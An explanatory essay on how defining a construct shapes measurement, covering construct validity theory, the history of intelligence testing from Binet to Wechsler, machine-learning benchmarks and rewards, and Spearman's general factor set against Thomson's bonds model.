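# How the definition of a target construct shapes research in intelligence and machine learning

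## From a concept to a number

Much research in psychology and artificial intelligence concerns qualities that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists study intelligence, anxiety and creativity, and AI developers want to know whether a system can reason or whether it is safe. Both groups can observe only behaviour, such as a person's test answers or the text a program produces. To study such a quality, which psychologists call a construct, researchers must first decide which behaviour counts as a sign of it and how to turn that behaviour into a number. A field's target construct is the quality it sets out to measure, explain or produce.

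Psychometricians, who study mental tests, have long summarized a person's performance on many tasks as a single intelligence score. In machine learning, where programs learn from data, developers similarly rank systems by their scores on shared tests and train many of them to increase a single numerical reward. In both fields, someone chose the questions and decided which answers earn credit, and later researchers work with the parts of the concept that those choices kept.

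### Four levels between the idea and the score

In *Measurement Validity* (2002), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described four levels between an idea and a number, which Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted to AI in *Position* (2025). The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what observable things will count. The measurement instrument is the set of questions, instructions and scoring rules that applies the definition, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

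The background concept of mathematical ability covers quick arithmetic, proving theorems, seeing which method fits a practical problem, and posing a question worth answering. People also want to measure mathematical ability for different reasons. Software engineers may care how accurate a program will be in one application (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*), while cognitive scientists may want to compare the program with human thinking.

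A definition picks out part of this. GSM8K is a widely used set of school word problems for language models, which are programs that generate text. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's target as multi-step mathematical reasoning, which leaves out proof and posing problems. Wallach and colleagues note that the makers of another test, MATH, had problem-solving in mind, while the makers of FrontierMath had in mind possible contributions to mathematical research. A system could therefore do well on MATH and badly on FrontierMath without contradiction.

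The test used to measure a concept narrows it further. GSM8K consists of questions with short answers, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the key. A lucky guess therefore earns the same point as a sound derivation, and a derivation that is sound except for a slip in its last line earns nothing. The choice of questions also limits what a score can show. Bean and colleagues use the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on AIME problems alone would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

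The last step is to average the answers into a single score. Suppose a test has 50 algebra questions and 50 geometry questions. A solver who gets all the algebra right and all the geometry wrong scores 50, and so does a solver who gets half of each right. The separate answers would distinguish the two solvers, but evaluators of AI systems routinely discard those answers once they have the total, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

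Separating the levels distinguishes two kinds of complaint. "This test leaves out proof" is an objection to the definition, while "The marking program rejects 0.5 when the key has ½" is an objection to the instrument, which a better marking program would resolve. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The definition is then only implicit in the questions and the code, where few people outside the field can find it and dispute it. Researchers also revise a definition when they discover what measuring it would require.

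### Operational definitions, proxies and correlations

An operational definition avoids arguments over what a construct means by defining it as whatever a particular procedure measures. A famous example is the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test. To take a plainer example, if a researcher defines an animal's hunger as the hours since its last meal, the construct and the measure are the same, so there is no need to check whether they match. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, replied that a theorist usually means more by a construct than its measure. Someone who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours as equivalent, because an animal that has been running has used more energy than one that has slept. Hours since feeding then become a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for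 the one the researcher cares about.

A proxy can become more trustworthy than the observation first used to justify it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People first had only touch to tell hot from cold, and they accepted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. But observers agreed more about the mercury than about their own sensations, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually worked out why heat expands mercury, and people stopped treating touch as the standard for temperature.

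Psychologists usually support a link between a proxy and a construct with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute it, a researcher restates each score as its distance from the average of its set, in units of the typical spread, then multiplies each person's two restated scores and averages the products. A correlation of 1 means the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means the two sets have no straight-line relation. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes along with variation in the other.

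Cronbach and Meehl use that square to put bounds on a test of creativity. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity. That suggests that at least 36 per cent of the variation reflects creativity, though this bound is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something irrelevant. The creative share of the variation then lies between 36 and 84 per cent. The upper bound depends on the definition, since a researcher who counted knowledge as part of creativity would have no reason to subtract the 16 per cent.

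A correlation shows that scores move together, but not why. Reification is the mistake of treating a statistical summary or a label as a real thing that causes the scores. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who begins with seven tests that fit a loose notion of intellect. Scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate. Reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch barely correlate with them or with each other, so the psychologist decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Later, a block test with mimed instructions turns out to be strongly related to whatever the four correlated tests have in common, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation. A psychologist who had already announced the discovery of a verbal faculty would have had to withdraw the claim. Cronbach and Meehl allow such claims, but they hold that anyone who calls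 a statistical dimension real takes on a substantial burden of proof.

### Construct validity

Before the 1950s, psychologists commonly judged a test by its correlation with some outside criterion. This works when the criterion is what the tester wants to predict. An employer who tests how well applicants manipulate blocks cares only whether the scores predict how well they will work. No such final criterion exists for anxiety or intelligence. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient is also fallible, and any better measure used to check it would itself need to be validated.

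Cronbach and Meehl therefore proposed to judge the interpretation of a score by all the predictions connected with it. These predictions come from what they called a nomological network, the set of laws, often only rough and statistical, that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. They give the example of a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no further support if X is used only to predict sweating. As evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, it is ambiguous, because X might measure academic ambition instead. So the researcher checks other measures and finds that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, and hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values.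 The weak correlations favour the anxiety interpretation, because a test of ambition should correlate with those last three measures, while a test of anxiety need not.

The example contains two ideas that later writers named. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, as between X and the anxiety scale. Discriminant validity is a measure's ability to tell different constructs apart. A mathematics test that correlates with other mathematics tests has convergent validity, but it may lack discriminant validity if it correlates just as well with a reading test. Watching people work can also expose this fault. Cronbach and Meehl note that if students' errors show that many of them misread the questions, a low mark can no longer be interpreted in the same way.

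When two tests do not agree as expected, we cannot tell from the correlation whether the problem is the first test, the second, or the assumption that they measure the same thing. People who define a construct differently will also draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not.

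Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea in 1995. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* named two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can measure something outside the construct, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that poor readers score too low. Which of these has happened depends on how the construct is defined. For example, skill in explaining mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power".

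Messick also held that judging a test's validity includes considering the consequences of using it. If a group does badly because the test is too narrow or contaminated, he considered the test at fault, but if the scores are sound and the outcome is still unwelcome, he regarded that as a problem of social policy. He resisted making consequences a separate type of validity, though Wallach and colleagues now list "consequential validity" beside the other kinds.

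In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected much of this tradition. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Everything else, including the web of correlations, is at best evidence of validity. If mathematical ability is only a name for several separate skills, then no test measures it as a single attribute, however well the scores predict exam results. They therefore wanted researchers to study how the attribute produces the answers instead of relying on its relations to other attributes.

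The two sides are closer in practice than they may seem, since Cronbach and Meehl recommended studying how people arrive at their answers, and Messick thought such studies might be the most illuminating of all. They disagree about what can be concluded from a good set of correlations. Borsboom and colleagues hold that correlations alone never establish that the attribute to be measured exists, which is a useful guard against reification. Their position is less helpful to someone who has to interpret a score before anyone has worked out what causes it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the causal account as a view of what validity is, and the rival tradition of building an argument for each interpretation as a guide to how people can know whether it holds.

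### Benchmarks and rewards

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same ideas to the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare machine-learning systems. A classic benchmark has four parts: a problem, a collection of examples divided into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public ranking. In MNIST, an early and famous benchmark, the problem is to identify the digit in a small grey image of handwriting. The error is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the evaluation images, where f(x) is the system's answer for image x, y is the correct digit, and ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The best methods now get about 99.87 per cent right. If the evaluation images are numerous, come independently from the same source as future ones, and have played no part in building the system, this figure is a fair estimate of how the system will do on new images of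 that kind. Interpreting it as progress in machine vision requires further assumptions, much as interpreting a test score as a person's intelligence does.

In reinforcement learning, developers use a number to change the system itself. At each step, the learning program, or agent, receives a description of its situation, chooses an action according to a rule called its policy, and receives a number called the reward. For a chess program, the designer might set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The program starts by playing mostly at random. After each batch of games, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely and those that led to less become less likely. Over many rounds, this raises the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and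 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the designer also hoped for elegant play, that hope doesn't affect the training, because the reward doesn't depend on elegance.

Developers can turn a test into a reward by scoring each answer. For example, a language model that answers a mathematics problem receives 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if not. Researchers dispute the reward hypothesis, which holds that one number can express every goal. They also dispute how long a measure stays linked to the construct once people train on it, which is the concern behind Goodhart's law.

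### Definition or demand

A definition could steer a field in several ways. Researchers keep the tests that fit it and throw out the rest, so later evidence tends to agree with it. Journals, funders and training algorithms reward whatever counts under it. Nobody scores what it leaves out, so gaps are easy to overlook. Branford and Kraft claim that benchmarks determine what type of AI systems developers build, because prestige, citations and trust go to whoever tops the ranking. They argue this from social theory and do not estimate the size of the effect.

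The obvious rival explanation is that someone needed to make a decision, and the definition followed from that need. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that benchmarking became the norm in AI after the American defence research agency DARPA adopted shared tasks and hidden test data in the late 1980s. Researchers had promised a great deal and delivered little, and the agency had to judge whether the work it funded was making progress. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar history for Alfred Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists valued it at first because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements, and would otherwise have dropped it, as they had dropped reaction time. Demand from schools had helped to select the measure, but psychologists came to trust it over teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained of the stupidity of a child with an IQ of 135, psychologists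 asked what had misled the teachers. To find out how much a definition contributes on its own, one would look for researchers who had the same funders and practical aims but defined the construct differently, or for a definition that stayed in use after the need for it had gone.

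## How intelligence came to be defined by its tests

### Binet's scale for the Paris schools

The first working intelligence scale came out of an administrative problem in Paris. The authorities wanted special classes for children who could not keep up with ordinary lessons, and the psychologist Alfred Binet joined a committee that had to find a way to identify these children. Doctors already used labels such as "imbecile" and "idiot", but Akbay notes in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that the meanings of these labels varied between countries and even between doctors.

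Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published their first scale in 1905. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) limited the task to a child's present condition. He did not ask whether a child's difficulties were inborn or predict whether they would last.

Binet had to decide what to test. According to Minton's (1998) introduction to Binet and Simon's paper, Francis Galton, who had tried to measure intelligence before Binet, believed that it depended on the sharpness of the senses. Binet answered that Helen Keller was very intelligent though blind and deaf. He also played down memory, because he was observing a girl whom he classed as an imbecile even though her memory far exceeded his own. He thought the essential faculty was judgement, or practical good sense.

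Convenience narrowed the definition further. Binet found that children tired after twenty minutes, and he wanted at least ten tests in that time, which left about two minutes for each. He had often given people five minutes to memorize a passage and found the results instructive, but dropped the exercise because it took too long. He also excluded reading and writing because he wanted to separate natural intelligence from schooling.

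By 1911 the scale had 54 tests arranged by age. Binet tried them on about 200 children and placed a test at age seven, for example, if roughly two thirds to three quarters of seven-year-olds passed it. A child who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a mental age of eight. Binet discarded a test if the pass rate hardly rose with age, and he preferred tests on which children already known to be bright did better than children known to be dull.

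Each of these seemingly commonsense rules adds something to the definition. Under the first, intelligence grows throughout childhood, so a mental quality that five-year-olds and ten-year-olds share equally cannot count. The second depends on a prior opinion of who is bright, which for schoolchildren came largely from teachers. Binet had excluded reading and writing from the questions, but teachers' ideas of a clever child could still influence which questions were kept.

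Binet thought his scale only ranked people's intelligence, and he did not claim that it measured intelligence as one measures length. Nobody can lay one person's intelligence alongside another's, as one can with two planks. For practical purposes, though, he considered the ranking as good as a measure.

### Terman's quotient

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published an American revision of Binet's test, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. He divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old with a mental age of eight had an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 80. The Paris schools had needed only to identify the children who were furthest behind, but Akbay points out that Binet's last revision could already rank ordinary children. Terman's quotient placed every child on a single scale with an average of 100.

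Terman adjusted his tests until the average score came out at 100. He tested about 1,000 children from schools in communities of average social standing, leaving out the foreign-born. If the typical six-year-old scored above or below a mental age of six, Terman moved some tests to another year or marked them more or less strictly. He needed three rounds of adjustments before average mental age matched actual age in every age group.

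Terman also changed the standard for judging a question. He sorted the children of each age into those with IQs below 90, from 90 to 109, and 110 or above, and he kept a question only if the top group passed it much more often than the bottom group. He was now using the total score to decide who was bright. One of Binet's tests checked whether a child could resist a misleading suggestion, which sounds like a fair test of judgement, but Terman dropped it because success on it had little to do with the total score. He held that a question that met his standard was beyond theoretical criticism, however unconvincing it looked.

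Terman's rule makes a test consistent by removing any question unrelated to all the others. This is useful because such a question may be badly worded, or children may pass it by luck. But it may also measure a real part of intelligence that the other questions miss, and the rule removes it in either case.

The teachers of these children had rated their intelligence on a five-point scale, and the ratings correlated 0.48 with IQ. Terman found that most serious disagreements involved children who were older or younger than their classmates. A teacher might call an eleven-year-old average because he kept up with a class of nine-year-olds. This explains those cases well, but Terman counted the agreements as support for the test and the disagreements as mistakes by the teachers, so the comparison could hardly have produced evidence against the test.

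### What the choice of questions decides

In 1916 Terman found that girls scored two or three points higher than boys on his intelligence test up to the age of 13. Based on teachers' ratings and school records, he thought the difference was probably real but too small to matter. For the 1937 revision of his test, he and Maud Merrill examined the results for each sex separately and eliminated tests that were less "fair" to one sex.

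Terman had also reported a larger gap between social classes. The typical child scored about seven points higher in the "superior" class than in the average class, and about seven points lower in the "inferior" class. He attributed this mostly to inborn endowment, citing teachers' rankings and progress at school among his evidence. A tester cannot determine from a difference in scores alone whether the questions are unfair or the groups really differ. So Terman and Merrill needed a view about the sexes before they could call a question unfair to one of them.

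The invented figures below show how much can depend on the rule for choosing questions. The third column gives the lead, in percentage points, of pupils teachers call bright over those they call dull.

| Question | Rise in pass rate from age 8 to 10 (points) | Lead of "bright" pupils (points) | Group A passing (%) | Group B passing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating digits backwards | 38 | 12 | 70 | 50 |
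| Finding rhymes | 34 | 17 | 65 | 55 |
| Explaining fables | 31 | 26 | 60 | 60 |
| Finding similarities | 27 | 29 | 55 | 60 |
| Making change | 18 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Arithmetic problems | 15 | 41 | 45 | 60 |

All six questions satisfy both of Binet's rules. Suppose the test has room for only four. How the groups compare then depends on how the tester chooses questions, even if the children are the same. A tester who keeps the four with the steepest rise with age chooses the top four rows, and group A averages 2.50 correct answers to group B's 2.25. A tester who keeps the four that agree best with teachers chooses the bottom four, and group B leads by 2.45 to 2.10. If a tester drops every question on which the groups differ by more than 10 points, three questions remain and the groups are almost level, at 1.80 and 1.75.

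The choice of questions also affects how scores are distributed. Suppose each child has an even chance of passing each of four questions, independently of the others. About 38 per cent of children will get two right, 25 per cent will get one, 25 per cent will get three, and 6 per cent will be at each extreme. With more questions, the distribution approaches the bell-shaped normal curve. If each child instead has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the four questions, about 66 per cent will get full marks and hardly anyone will score below two. On real tests, children who pass one question are more likely to pass another, which spreads the scores out, but difficulty still affects the distribution in the same way. Akbay cites the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who observed in 1942 that testers could set the difficulty of the questions to produce many different distributions of "intelligence".

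In 1916 Terman treated the symmetry of his scores as a discovery about children. About a third of the children had IQs between 96 and 105, and 2.3 per cent fell in each of the bands 66–75 and 126–135. By 1937 he and Merrill were more cautious. They wanted a scale with equal units, so that the step from 90 to 100 would represent the same amount of intelligence as the step from 100 to 110. Their only statistical method for making such a scale was to assume that intelligence follows a normal curve and fit the scale to it. They acknowledged that the assumption might be false but said, in a passage Akbay quotes, that they were "in the unfortunate position of having to assume the answer in advance".

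The assumption does no harm if the test is used only for ranking, because stretching or squeezing a scale leaves everyone in the same order. It matters when someone claims that one gap is twice as large as another, or cites the shape of the curve as evidence of how intelligence is naturally distributed.

David Wechsler, the chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, gave up the quotient in the adult scale he published in 1939. Mental growth slows, so mental age makes little sense for a forty-year-old. The quotient was also unsteady in childhood. A child who stayed equally far below average, relative to the spread of scores at each age, would have had an IQ of 76 at six and 84 at fourteen. Wechsler instead compared people with others their age. He set the average IQ at 100 and the 25th percentile of a normal curve at 90. A person's IQ could now stay constant through life even if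 their abilities grew and declined, as long as they kept the same rank among people their age.

### Rival definitions and their critics

Psychologists were testing intelligence on a large scale before they had agreed on what it was. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers how they defined intelligence and how group tests could best measure it. Terman defined it as abstract thinking, Edward Thorndike as the power to give good responses from the standpoint of truth or fact, and Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations. These definitions would call for different tests. A test of adaptation to new situations, for example, should avoid anything the person has practised.

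In the symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Louis Thurstone defined intelligence as the capacity to hold back an instinctive response at an early stage and change it by imagining alternatives. On this view, a person who pauses to think may be showing high intelligence. Thurstone therefore doubted that timed tests lasting a few minutes could fairly assess deliberate, profound thinkers.

He was also unsure that anyone had ever measured "intelligence as such". Most testers wanted to predict success at something in particular, such as college or selling. He thought they could do so without isolating intelligence, as long as they checked each test directly against what it was supposed to predict. A common mistake was to assume that a new test must be useful because it correlated highly with a useful older one. If the new test correlates 0.7 with the old one, and the old one correlates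 0.5 with college marks, the correlation between the new test and college marks could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Mismeasure of Man*, later found the same kind of error behind many mass-marketed tests, whose makers took a strong correlation with the Stanford-Binet as proof that the tests measured intelligence.

Walter Lippmann (1922), a political journalist, brought the dispute to the public in six essays for the *New Republic*. During the First World War, psychologists had given group tests to army recruits and concluded that the average American adult had a mental age of about 14. In *The Mental Age of Americans*, he ridiculed the alarm that followed, since average adults cannot be less intelligent than the average adult. Terman had put the average adult's mental age between 15 and 17 after testing fewer than 400 adults and adolescents, including business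 men, unemployed men and high-school students. If a far larger sample averaged 14, the sensible conclusion was that Terman had set the level too high.

In *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, Lippmann described how testers guess which abilities matter in life, invent puzzles that might call for them, and keep the puzzles that the right proportion of children can solve. A tester can use the pass rates to decide where to place a puzzle, but not to determine whether it tests intelligence. *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* added that a normal curve proves nothing, because scoring children by the number of heads in a series of coin flips would produce one too.

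Lippmann reported that the army's test for people literate in English correlated 0.80 with its test for everyone else, and he accepted that the various tests measured roughly the same capacities, which would now be called convergent validity. But he said the tests came from a common stock and might all favour the kind of mind that is good at newspaper puzzles.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring based his famous definition on regularities that any tester could confirm. People's scores change little when they repeat a test, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and children tend to keep their rank as they grow. He proposed to call whatever lies behind these regularities intelligence "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He also insisted that intelligence was only one part of mental life, and he considered the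 evidence that people inherit it inconclusive. His definition was a modest starting point, and he cautioned readers not to take the everyday meaning of the word for granted.

Boring then used the definition to answer critics who complained that the tests penalised people who work slowly but well. He replied that intelligence resembles power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so people who need longer have less of it. If they also work more accurately, he considered that a special ability and not intelligence as the tests test it. He thought that competent army surgeons who had scored low had merely taken relatively long to acquire their skill.

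Two years before Boring, Thurstone had also considered the tests' emphasis on speed. He concluded that the tests missed a kind of intelligence, whereas Boring concluded that the slow workers lacked it. Experiments with the existing tests could not have settled this disagreement, which was about whether speed belongs in the definition of intelligence. Boring had left the definition open to revision, but he proposed to extend it mainly by correlating other abilities with test scores. Researchers could use that method to find which abilities go along with the tests, but not to discover that the tests had left something out.

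### The closed circle and the thermometer

Akbay argues that defining, measuring and validating intelligence became circular. Testers began with an academic idea of intelligence and chose school-like tasks to suit it. They checked the results against teachers' opinions, school marks and older tests, none of which was independent of that idea. Terman and Merrill, for example, judged their 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet by how well it agreed with the original. Researchers then built theories from the correlations between scores, most famously Charles Spearman's theory of a single general factor, and later judged new tests by how well they fitted such theories.

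Akbay calls this process "degenerate bootstrapping". Bootstrapping means improving an imperfect definition and an imperfect instrument by using each to correct the other, and Akbay accepts that any young science has to do it. In this case, he says, the tests became more reliable and less biased, but psychologists learned little more from them about what intelligence is.

He contrasts intelligence tests with the thermometer, which Cronbach and Meehl also used as an example. The philosopher Hasok Chang told its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The early thermoscope responded to air pressure as well as heat, so its reading could change when the temperature had not. Once investigators understood that pressure was interfering, they could build an instrument that shut it out, and they went on refining theory and instrument in light of each other. Temperature is also not defined by how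 mercury behaves in a tube, so a physicist can say that a mercury thermometer is wrong, whereas someone who defines intelligence as what the tests test cannot say that the tests are wrong.

Intelligence testing, by contrast, lacked an account of how the ability produces the answers. When a question did not fit, testers had little besides other scores to explain why. But evidence from outside the scores, such as the knowledge that a recruit could not read English, did change the tests. Critics of the Stanford-Binet pointed out that it relied heavily on language and could make people who spoke little English, or who were anxious about speaking, look mentally deficient. The army's non-verbal test and Wechsler's scale both responded to that weakness.

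Akbay also emphasizes practical demand. Psychology was under pressure to be useful before it had a theory, and schools, the army and test publishers all wanted rankings. *Time* reported in 1937 that the Stanford-Binet had supplied IQs for about 250,000 people the previous year. A school that needed to sort pupils by September had little reason to wait for an account of how children think. Demand therefore explains much of the tests' spread, but not why Terman and Merrill removed a difference between the sexes, since a school could have used the rankings either way.

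Defenders of the tests reply that the scores predict school achievement and, less strongly, performance at work. This is a serious answer to the charge that testers manufactured their results. A tester can choose questions that produce equal averages for boys and girls or a normal curve, which Lippmann's coin flips would also produce, but choosing questions this way does not make the scores predict who does well in a job years later.

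Akbay answers that several of these outcomes are too closely tied to the tests to count as independent checks. School examinations contain similar tasks, and entry to a prestigious occupation depends heavily on schooling. Wechsler had similarly objected that success at school was an odd standard for validating Binet's scale, because Binet built it to improve on teachers' judgements. Wechsler nevertheless went on using such standards himself. The objection is weaker for job performance, which supervisors can observe without setting anything like a test.

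We can know that a test predicts well without knowing what it measures. Lippmann had made this point about schools, where a test might be excellent for grading children without being a reliable test of intelligence. Thurstone went further. He expected tests to predict better if they also picked up other qualities that matter for success, such as persistence. Adding persistence to the score might then improve predictions of college marks but make the score a less pure measure of intelligence as Thurstone's colleagues had defined it.

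## How many test scores become one general factor

Combining several tests into one score is easiest to defend when the same people tend to do well on all of them, as they do on mental tests. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to be better than average at arithmetic, block puzzles and repeating digits. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Thurstone (1934) argued in *The Vectors of Mind* that people have several distinct mental abilities, but even he accepted that it is hard to find two tasks that call for intelligence and correlate negatively.

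The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that summarises what scores on different cognitive tests have in common. It is well established as a summary, but psychologists disagree about whether it is also a cause, meaning something in the mind or brain that varies between people and makes those who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Charles Spearman published his study of "general intelligence" in 1904, a year before Binet's first scale. Unlike Binet, he wanted to measure the simplest mental act that still seemed intellectual to him, and chose telling two sensations apart. He tested 24 children from a Berkshire village school one at a time in his house, and found the smallest difference each could detect between two musical notes, two shades of grey and two weights. He then compared the results with ratings of the children's cleverness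 in school and their common sense outside it.

The correlations between the intelligence ratings and the sensory tests averaged only 0.38, but Spearman argued that measurement error made the relation look weaker than it was. Error that makes two ratings of the same quality differ also lowers their correlations with other measures. To correct for this, he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), where 0.55 was the average correlation among the intelligence ratings and 0.25 the average among the sensory tests. The result was about 1, and he concluded that whatever the intelligence ratings had in common was identical to whatever the sensory tests had in common.

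To check his formula, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The bands they hit correlated 0.52, and his formula corrected this to 1. So the formula gives 1 when two sets of measurements share a single target. But the experiment could not rule out other causes of a corrected correlation of 1, and the psychologist Godfrey Thomson later described one.

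At a boys' preparatory school, Spearman compared examination results in four subjects with a pitch test and a ranking of the boys' musical ability. He found these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
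| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

The columns of the correlation table are nearly proportional. Classics correlates with French, pitch and music about 1.2 times as strongly as English does, and with mathematics 1.1 times as strongly. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. He explained it by supposing that all intellectual activities draw on one common function, "or group of functions", and that each also draws on something specific to it. After correcting for error, he put the common function's share at 99 per cent for classics, 74 per cent for mathematics and 49 per cent for music.

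Spearman reported these figures more precisely than his small samples justified. The correlation of 0.66 between pitch and classics came from 22 boys who were learning music. By the usual modern formula, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.85. Spearman also knew of results from Columbia University that fitted his hierarchy only loosely. He set them aside because university students choose their subjects and decide how hard to work at each. He may have been right, but he also excluded the data that fitted his theory worst.

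### One ability, worked through

Take four tests, with the scores in units of spread from the average. In Spearman's model, a person's score on each test is

score = loading × g + specific part.

A test's factor loading is its correlation with the general factor, g. Suppose the loading is 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for block puzzles and 0.5 for repeating digits. The part of each score that is specific to its test has no correlation with g or with the specific parts of the other scores.

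The correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is then the average of this product:

(0.8g + s₁)(0.7g + s₂) = 0.56g² + 0.8gs₂ + 0.7gs₁ + s₁s₂.

The average of g² is 1, because g is also in units of its own spread. The other three terms average zero, because the specific parts are unrelated to everything else. This leaves 0.56, the product of the two loadings. The same rule gives all six correlations:

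| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Blocks | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Blocks | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

The same six figures appear within a larger table that Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, used to teach Spearman's theory.

Researchers have to calculate the loadings from the correlations. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is √0.64 = 0.8. This calculation needs only three tests, and it will usually produce a loading on g whatever made the tests correlate. A researcher therefore needs a fourth test to check whether one factor is enough.

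Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs in each split gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. All three products equal 0.168, because each is the four loadings multiplied together. The differences between such products are called tetrad differences, and with a single common factor they are all zero. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic also both depend on reading, which raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. The first product becomes 0.198, two of the tetrad differences become 0.03, and one factor no longer fits the correlations. Sampling error also moves tetrad differences in real data away from zero, so Spearman looked for values close to zero.

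Another common summary is the first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variation in the scores. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the total's variance. The best weights for our table are about 0.55, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.43, which give a total with a variance of 2.27. Each of the four tests has a variance of 1, so the component accounts for 2.27 ÷ 4, or about 57 per cent, of the variance in the scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, no component could account for more than 25 per cent.

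In this example g is responsible for 43.5 per cent of the variation, less than the component's 57 per cent. Its share of each test is the square of that test's loading on g, and 43.5 is the average of the four shares (64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent). The component's figure is larger because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. The 57 per cent that the component "explains" therefore measures how strongly the tests correlate, but does not show why they correlate.

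### The same table with no general ability

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Thomson had realised by 1914 that such data did not require a general factor. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds. A bond might be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Each test draws on some of the bonds at random, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones.

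Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, all equally important, and being strong in one says nothing about a person's strength in any other. Vocabulary uses 64 per cent of them, arithmetic 49 per cent, blocks 36 per cent and digits 25 per cent. Of the 6,400 bonds that vocabulary uses, we would expect 49 per cent, or 3,136, to be among the bonds for arithmetic as well. If each test score is the sum of its bonds, the correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

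3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56.

If two tests use shares p and q of N bonds, their expected correlation is pqN ÷ √(pN × qN), which simplifies to √(pq). For blocks and digits, this is √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30. The other four pairs also match the table, because each share is the square of one of Spearman's loadings. With this many bonds, chance differences in which ones are drawn would rarely change a correlation by more than 0.01.

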